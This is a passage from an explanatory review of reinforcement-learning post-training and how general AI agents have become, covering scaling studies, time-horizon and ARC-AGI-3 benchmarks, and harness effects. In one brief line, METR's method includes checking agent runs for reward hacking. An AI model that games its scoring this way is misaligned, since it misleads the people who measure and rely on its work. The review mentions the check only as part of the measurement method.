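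*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a task in which every step of a solution can be checked. The model had to shorten strings of symbols by following fixed rules. For example, one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Hard problems needed more steps than the model had room to write. During reinforcement learning, it began turning "bae" into "a" in a single step, and it collected and reused many such shortcuts.

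The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because the model also copied any invalid moves in them. GRPO, which compares successes with failures on the same problem, discourages moves that are more common in failures.

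The shortcuts were new, but the model built them from rules it had learned in pretraining. Both experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce solutions the base model could not find in practice, provided the model learned the components in pretraining.

### Agents that can look things up

An agent can also obtain information that pretraining did not supply. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the film before it knows whose nationality to search for. If the facts are missing from its weights, more attempts without a search tool won't help much. But an agent with the same tool can look them up even before reinforcement learning, so the researchers compared agents before and after that training.

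The experiment used a 7B Qwen model and 100 questions of this chained kind, with 64 attempts at each. The base agent solved 77 questions at least once, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent never did, and failed one that the base agent solved. This is weak evidence of new ability, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if the two agents were equally good. On a single attempt, the base agent's success rate was slightly higher, at 36.3% compared with 33.5%.

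The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third agent, which imitated expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent missed, and missed one that the imitating agent solved.

Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion of ability, but also think training reweighted strategies the base agent already had. Neither the base agent nor the trained one gained much from more than two rounds of searching. The trained agent improved mostly at turning what it found into a correct answer. The 2026 review *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* still describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

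Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found clearer gains on longer tasks. Their trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, unlike the mathematics models. But this advantage depended on how many turns the agent had. The table shows pass@8 for a model with 4 billion weights:

| Task | Untrained, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | Trained, all turns |
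|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Using software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The researchers then put both agents in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent did better in 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of lake situations. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. So training had mainly improved the agent's ability to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

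The agent did poorly under tight turn limits partly because of how it was trained. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns during training, its programming score with a quarter of the turns rose to 38.1%, above the untrained model's, and its score with all the turns did not fall.

### Is reliability a new ability?

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses similar arithmetic to argue that errors in language models compound.

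With 1,000 attempts, even the weaker agent would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once, so pass@1000 would show almost no difference between the two. A sceptic could conclude that training had created nothing new. That might be fair for a mathematical proof, where a computer can check every attempt and discard the failures, but it makes little sense for a company's payroll, because the agent can't run it 1,000 times to get it right once.

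For longer tasks, extra attempts are no longer a realistic alternative. Over 200 steps, the agent with 99% per-step reliability succeeds 13% of the time, and the one with 90% succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. The weaker agent can already do the task in principle, but in practice nobody will see it succeed. Zhu and colleagues' agents show a milder version of this. The trained agent's individual actions were fairly likely under the base model, but the base model was far less likely than the trained agent to produce the whole successful sequence.

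An agent can become this reliable without making fewer mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 10% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it completes the 50-step task 61% of the time.

Greater reliability on long tasks reasonably counts as a new ability, even if the agent could already do every step. An agent whose success rate on such tasks rises from 0.5% to 61% has gained some general agency, and would also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

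But making an agent more reliable at steps it already knows does not teach it a new one. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 49 steps right but only a 1 in 1,000 chance on the remaining one. It would complete the task about 0.06% of the time. With eight rollouts per group, only about one group in 200 would contain a success to train on.

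## How much does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

An agent that rarely finds the right step can still learn it if the developer pays for enough attempts. If one group of rollouts in 200 contains a success, 20,000 groups give the agent about 100 successes to learn from. Whether this is worth the money depends on how much a model improves with more compute. Developers have been able to estimate this for pretraining since about 2020 using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the results of large ones. The first large study of this kind for reinforcement learning on language models came out in October 2025.

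### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, after setting aside 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. After a quick early rise, its pass rate (the share of correct attempts) followed an S-shaped curve:

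pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^steepness)

The ceiling is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and the steepness determines how sharply the pass rate rises around that point.

Take a hypothetical model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

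| GPU-hours | Pass rate with steepness 1 | Pass rate with steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a steepness of 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours adds 16 points. The next tenfold increase, to 1 million hours, takes ten times as many additional hours and adds about three points.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve with a ceiling to the pass rate over the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run stayed close to the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. When they fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt.

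This prediction was easier than it sounds. The fitted curve has a midpoint of about 10,900 hours and a steepness of 1.70, so the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and the next 50,000 added less than 5% of that total. The test therefore shows that one can predict how a run flattens out, which helps a developer decide when to stop, but not that one can predict a large improvement before it happens.

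The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, but delayed the midpoint from about 2,500 hours to 11,300. Because of that delay, a developer comparing the two token limits in a short run would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

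A larger model helped more than any of this. Llama-4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion weights for each token, had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain Scout, but it suggests that a developer whose small model is close to its ceiling should switch to a larger one rather than keep training.

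### Better at the same kind of problem

The 1,000 test problems were a random sample from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve measures how well a model learns the kind of problem it trains on. Using more compute meant repeating the same training problems. A model's score could rise as the curve predicts without the model getting any better at a different task, such as running an online shop.

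Scores on a separate mathematics competition rose too, but in runs that used small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the model kept improving on the test problems. The researchers also trained one model on mathematics and programming together. Its ceiling in mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 for a model trained on mathematics alone. The difference is within their margin of error of 0.02, so training on programming apparently neither raised nor lowered the ceiling in mathematics. The researchers leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

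Meta has since made a broader claim about Muse Spark, a model it announced in April 2026. The company says its reinforcement learning now delivers "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). In Meta's published charts, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rise by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. Accuracy also rises smoothly on tasks the model did not train on.

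This is the kind of evidence that would support the laboratories' bet, but it comes from the company selling the model, and tasks left out of training can still be very similar to those in it. The rise in pass@16 also doesn't settle whether training adds new abilities, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

### More attempts or more updates

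A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. They measured compute in rollouts:

compute = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 16.4 million rollouts allows 64,000 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 1,000 updates with 512. Smaller groups of rollouts per problem improved the model faster at first but levelled off sooner, so the best group size grew with the budget until it reached 512. Larger groups, of up to 2,048 rollouts, did no better.

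On easy problems, the extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent at those it could already solve. On hard problems, they turned up rare successes, so the model came to solve a wider range. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar difference in their arithmetic experiments.

Cheng and colleagues think the levelling off should be expected when the base model and the set of problems stay the same. If so, a laboratory can't keep improving a model by adding compute alone. It also needs new tasks or a better pretrained model.

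In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for similar laws outside language models, in a shooter video game called Starpilot and a survival game called Craftax. They found that an agent's average game score was hard to predict from smaller runs. They had more success predicting Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. To calculate the ratings, they had two agents play the same levels separately and counted the one with the higher score as the winner of each level.

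In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the agent with more compute wins about 78% of the time against the other. The predictions held for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but progress was less regular than the overall trend suggested, and the best model size did not always grow with the budget. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment. A smooth curve in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory will gain from training agents to run a business.

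### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach a model anything because it provides so little information.

A pass-or-fail score answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the answer is easy to guess. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is:

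bits per rollout = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail result provides one bit of information. At 25%, the rate in the DeepChem example, it provides 0.81 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because almost every result is an expected failure. The length of the rollout makes no difference, since a model that fails after a million tokens gets the same single score as one that fails after a hundred.

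In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. A new model choosing among tens of thousands of possible tokens can learn up to about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits once the model is good at predicting text. At that rate, a model can learn about 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens of pretraining, but at most one bit from a rollout of the same length. For a rollout of a million tokens, which Ord thinks is realistic for the hardest tasks agents could do in 2025, the ratio is three million to one.

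These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that actual learning may not follow them. Scoring partial success would supply more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Richer scoring can also require more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, a 2026 study of how to divide a fixed training budget, notes that using another model to score intermediate reasoning adds compute.

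Ord thinks reinforcement learning has worked anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and this is the part of his argument that matters most for general agency. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but practice at one game usually got in the way of learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, so users kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning on chosen tasks makes up more of the training.

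### Few bits, well aimed

The repair model from the beginning shows why counting bits can mislead. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 20% to 39% in about 300,000 rollouts. If we count only whether each rollout passed or failed, they supplied at most 300,000 bits. Pretraining offers that much in 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but training on one more novel would not make a model twice as good at fixing software.

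*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that reinforcement learning can work even though the reward contains very little information, because all of that information is about whether the task succeeded. It contrasts this with pretraining, where most of what a model learns has nothing to do with completing a particular task.

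The post's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts tends to work worse than reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same with their symbol puzzles. Imitation gives the model something to learn from every token, so it would easily win if the number of bits were what mattered. The post suggests that imitation does worse because the few tokens that decided the outcome get lost among the many that didn't.

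But a bit of information about the right thing can still be hard to learn from, because GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same credit, and a longer task contains more actions that might have affected the result. So this reply doesn't resolve Ord's concern about long tasks, even if his ratio of millions to one exaggerates it.

The post's view of breadth also matches Ord's. It describes reinforcement learning as moving a model a short distance in a very precise direction. That is enough for a task the model can nearly do already, but not for learning a language from nothing. Since the reward covers only the training tasks, the model improves at those and stays about the same, or gets slightly worse, at everything else. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches each skill efficiently, but producing a general agent would still require either very broad practice or a pretrained model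 that is already close to being one.

### A million times more compute

Eleven days after making the argument about information, Ord tried to measure the returns directly in *How Well Does RL Scale?* OpenAI had published two charts when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising with more reinforcement learning. The other showed the score rising with more inference compute, which is the compute the finished model uses on each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord could see that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase.

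He reasons as follows:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
2. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as much.
3. Getting the full rise from training would therefore take two hundredfold increases, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000.
4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Estimates by Jones (2021) and the research organisation Epoch AI imply that matching such a step with inference alone takes about 1,000 times more inference compute.
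5. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so matching a GPT step takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 times more of it.

A later chart for OpenAI's o3 model fits the third step. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. The argument comes from *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), which Oxford's research archive lists as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

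If the returns are so poor, it may seem odd that laboratories got so much out of this training. Ord's answer is that they started with very little of it. This table shows what each tenfold increase does to the total cost of training, counting pretraining as 1:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
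| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first few increases add little to the cost of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was still in that range, using 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Grok 4 appears to have reached the third row, based on a chart xAI showed at the model's launch in July 2025. A further millionfold increase from there would require replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and running them would use five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the leading laboratories might be able to afford one more tenfold increase, after which scaling reinforcement learning would no longer bring cheap gains.

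### Thin data and falling costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more inference often costs less than more training. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use long chains of reasoning well, which customers pay for each time. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because Ord estimated it from a few points on charts with missing numbers.

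Ord's estimate of a million is 1,000 raised to the power of 2, where 2 is the ratio of the slopes of two lines, so a small error in that ratio changes the estimate greatly. If the ratio were 1.5, the estimate would be about 32,000, and if the slopes were equal, it would be 1,000. The base of 1,000 is also uncertain, because Jones's estimate comes from programs that play board games.

Better methods could change the slope. Epoch points out that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison shows only that the slope can vary with the method. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget. Yet even if better methods doubled the slope and cut Ord's million-fold increase in reinforcement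 learning compute to 1,000-fold, a developer already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would need about 500 times its current total. Epoch's reply makes Ord's estimate much less reliable, but it doesn't show that developers could afford enough compute for large gains.

Epoch's other objection is that the cost of using the models falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at around a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

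Epoch adds that much of this trend comes from small, cheap models, which seem more brittle and whose abilities benchmarks may overstate. Falling prices suggest that long reasoning won't stay unaffordable. They are weaker evidence of how much further the best models can improve, because the price falls only for abilities that some model already has.

### Better environments and the existing trend

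In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against another reason some people expected a jump in progress. They thought laboratories had scaled up compute but trained on poor environments, so performance would leap once they bought good ones.

He agrees that environments will get better and that this will matter, but he argues that the existing trend already includes such improvements, so extending the trend and then adding a bonus for better environments counts them twice. AI progress looks steady from outside because many separate advances add up, though each feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments probably drove a good part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025.

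One objection is that laboratories had only just started to take environments seriously. Greenblatt answers that they would be taking effort away from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection is that models will soon build good environments for themselves. He expects this to happen gradually, with models first helping people build mediocre ones. Systems such as EnvFactory and SPADE are so far consistent with this, since they produce environments automatically but the measured gains are moderate.

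His spending estimates show how much room there was for improvement. A laboratory willing to spend $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. He guesses that training on one difficult software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, for 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. It would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task, especially since laboratories can reuse it for later models.

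### Progress in 2026

Greenblatt's forecasts proved too cautious. By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly under 30%. He also expected AI agents to succeed about half the time, by the end of 2026, at some software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas.

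This counts against his expectation of steady progress in software. It is weaker evidence against his argument about environments, since faster progress could also have come from better pretrained models, more compute or better harnesses. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes because laboratories seldom publish how much compute they use for each stage of training.

Ord's estimate is hard to test for the same reason. He expected developers to keep spending more on inference and never claimed that models would stop improving when cheap scaling ended. The rapid progress after October 2025 is therefore compatible with his estimate, whether or not cheap scaling has ended. Testing his figure would require a chart like OpenAI's for a recent model, with the numbers included.

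Ord's prediction about breadth is easier to check. In a separate analysis of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and laboratories have focused their training. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike most of their training. These results match Ord's prediction, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

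## How general are the agents built so far?

Outsiders rarely know how much reinforcement learning went into a commercial agent, but they can measure how well it does tasks. Researchers have built separate tests for long tasks, unfamiliar settings and open-ended work.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research nonprofit, tests agents on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates.

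For most tasks, METR finds the length by paying skilled professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task, checks for reward hacking, and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^steepness)

Take a hypothetical agent with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 1:

| Human working time | Chance of success |
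|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

This agent's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so anyone who wants dependable work from it needs to give it tasks much shorter than the headline four hours.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024.

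Equal multiples may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 was below 30 minutes, while the later increase to 12 hours was above it. If Fithian is right, the recent growth is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

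### Why the longest readings are unreliable

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The tasks in its original collection took people between one second and 16 hours. With a steepness of 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon would complete 80%. If there were ten such tasks, the second agent would complete on average only three more than the first, and luck could easily account for that difference.

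METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Longer estimates also depend more on how the data are analysed. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

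In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

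An agent's time horizon also doesn't show how uneven its abilities are. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded or failed all six times on only about 3% of the tasks. So an agent with a two-hour horizon reliably completes some two-hour tasks and consistently fails at others, and how long a task takes a person isn't enough to predict whether the agent can do it.

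### Outside software

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent had a 12-hour horizon in software, its horizon in an area three orders of magnitude behind would be about 43 seconds.

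Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each comes with clear instructions and needs no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer rather than an experienced employee. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

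That goes too far, because agents that became so much better at long programming tasks probably also became more useful to programmers. But the objection is stronger as a point about generality. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which developers also look for in training tasks, so they resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning. A longer time horizon on them is therefore weak evidence that agents can handle other kinds of work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

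### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how agents handle unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, replaced the static puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. At each turn, the player sees a grid, chooses an action, and sees what changes. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover what the guards do and what counts as winning. Later levels keep the same basic rules and add new objects or obstacles.

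*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for these games, explains that the score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needed to finish it. An agent gets 100% for matching the human baseline, up to 115% for using fewer actions, and less than 100% for using more. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a game had five levels with weights of 1 to 5, an agent that finished only the first three could score at most 6/15, or 40%.

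The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public ones.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the benchmark as the only general test of agents that AI had not yet mastered. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three scores used ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface.

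Using a harness with OpenAI's own memory features, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected agents to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Astra wrote compact notes on how each game worked, such as a formula for the lengths of several mechanisms, and used them to plan sequences of moves. In Chollet's terms, it needed little experience of each new game, although his definition would also count its experience from training.

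These are strong results for adaptation to unfamiliar settings. But every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness. A laboratory could also build thousands of similar games to train on, which would make the hidden ones more familiar. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 say such targeted training had weakened the earlier ARC tests. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

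### Is the ability in the model or the harness?

With the second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, it replaced older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

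| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

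OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explains it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

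Neither setting gives a model any information about a game's rules, so Astra had to work them out itself. The harness supplied the working memory Astra needed to make full use of what it had figured out. The ability to infer rules and plan moves is in the weights, but the ability to build on those inferences over hundreds of moves depends on both the weights and the harness. Even with a better harness, Sol scored far below Astra, although OpenAI's figure for Sol and ARC Prize's figure for Astra come from different sets of games.

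People can reasonably disagree about which of Astra's scores to use as a measure of general intelligence. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the standard harness. OpenAI answers that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that deletes the reasoning misrepresents what customers get. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, smaller models lost points when their harness changed, which suggests that part of the gap between Astra's scores also comes from the standard harness being less like the one Astra trained with. A more general agent would be less sensitive to an unfamiliar harness, but a person who forgot the reasons for each move would struggle too.

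Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, models of the patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness it develops, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product is correct, much of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the official leaderboard also depends on how the harness handles information.

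Commercial games provide some evidence from outside the benchmark. OpenAI says Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2 by operating the computer as a player would. Slay the Spire 2 came out after Sol's training data ended. These successes show that Sol's abilities extend beyond text and code, but they are only a few examples that OpenAI chose to publicise, so they can't establish how often an agent would succeed with ordinary software.

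### Work inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did better at communication than at programming, even though computers can check code. Some of the programming may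 have been much harder than the communication, and software that passes its tests can still be hard to use or maintain.

The AI writer Ramez Naam thinks such data should replace benchmarks in forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and a general index of AI ability were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

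Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam notes that an expert who knows a project might finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers on whom METR bases its times. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gaps would be about threefold and fourfold. The gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. Since OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, many times longer than their 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

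Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models as agents on Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's work is only one kind of office work, but this result suggests that an agent can lead a wide range of benchmarks and still not work to an employer's standard.

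### Open-ended research

Research is a demanding test of general agency because much of it is deciding what to try. METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it.

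GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1% improvement takes human contributors about $2,500 worth of time, so Opus 4.8's result was worth less than $4,000 of human work. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. However, the agents started from a record that people had already optimised, which made further gains hard to find. Newer models might also do better.

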